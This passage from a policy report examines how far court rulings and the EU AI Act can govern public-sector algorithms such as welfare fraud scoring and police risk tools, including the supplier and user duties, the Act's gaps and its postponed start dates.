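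Court rulings are more binding than an auditor's advice, but they often cover less than campaigners hope. The SyRI judgment, for example, did not affect municipal fraud scores. Both SyRI and the Welsh police's facial recognition had also been in use for three years or more before judges ruled against them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act should combine powers that other overseers hold separately. It requires suppliers to address accuracy, and it lets national authorities demand the evidence and order a system off the market. It classes some systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits and some that police use to assess people. A system that does only minor preparatory work is normally exempt from this classification, unless it profiles individuals.

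The Act divides the duties for these systems between supplier and user:

- The supplier must manage risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions.
- The public body must have trained people oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if it appears to put people's rights at risk. Before first use it must assess the likely effect on fundamental rights, and it must register its use.

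For most of these uses, the supplier assesses its own compliance, so the Act does not guarantee independent validation. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. A public body may also rely on an earlier rights assessment in similar cases, which could encourage copying like Kent Police's from Essex. The Act does not cover software that only applies rules written by people, so it might not cover a points-based spreadsheet like the Dutch fraud scorecard.

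The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for listed uses such as benefits and policing now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

Public bodies may have even longer to comply for older tools. BABL AI's *Denmark’s Automated Welfare System Under Fire for Surveillance and Discrimination* gives 2030 as the deadline for welfare fraud systems, which matches the Act's longer transition for systems public authorities already use. A municipality that starts using an existing product before December 2027 might have more than two years before the duties apply, unless the supplier significantly changes the design. The Act does not bind police forces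 and councils in Britain or agencies in the United States, where PredPol, Rapid Safety Feedback and risk-based verification spread.
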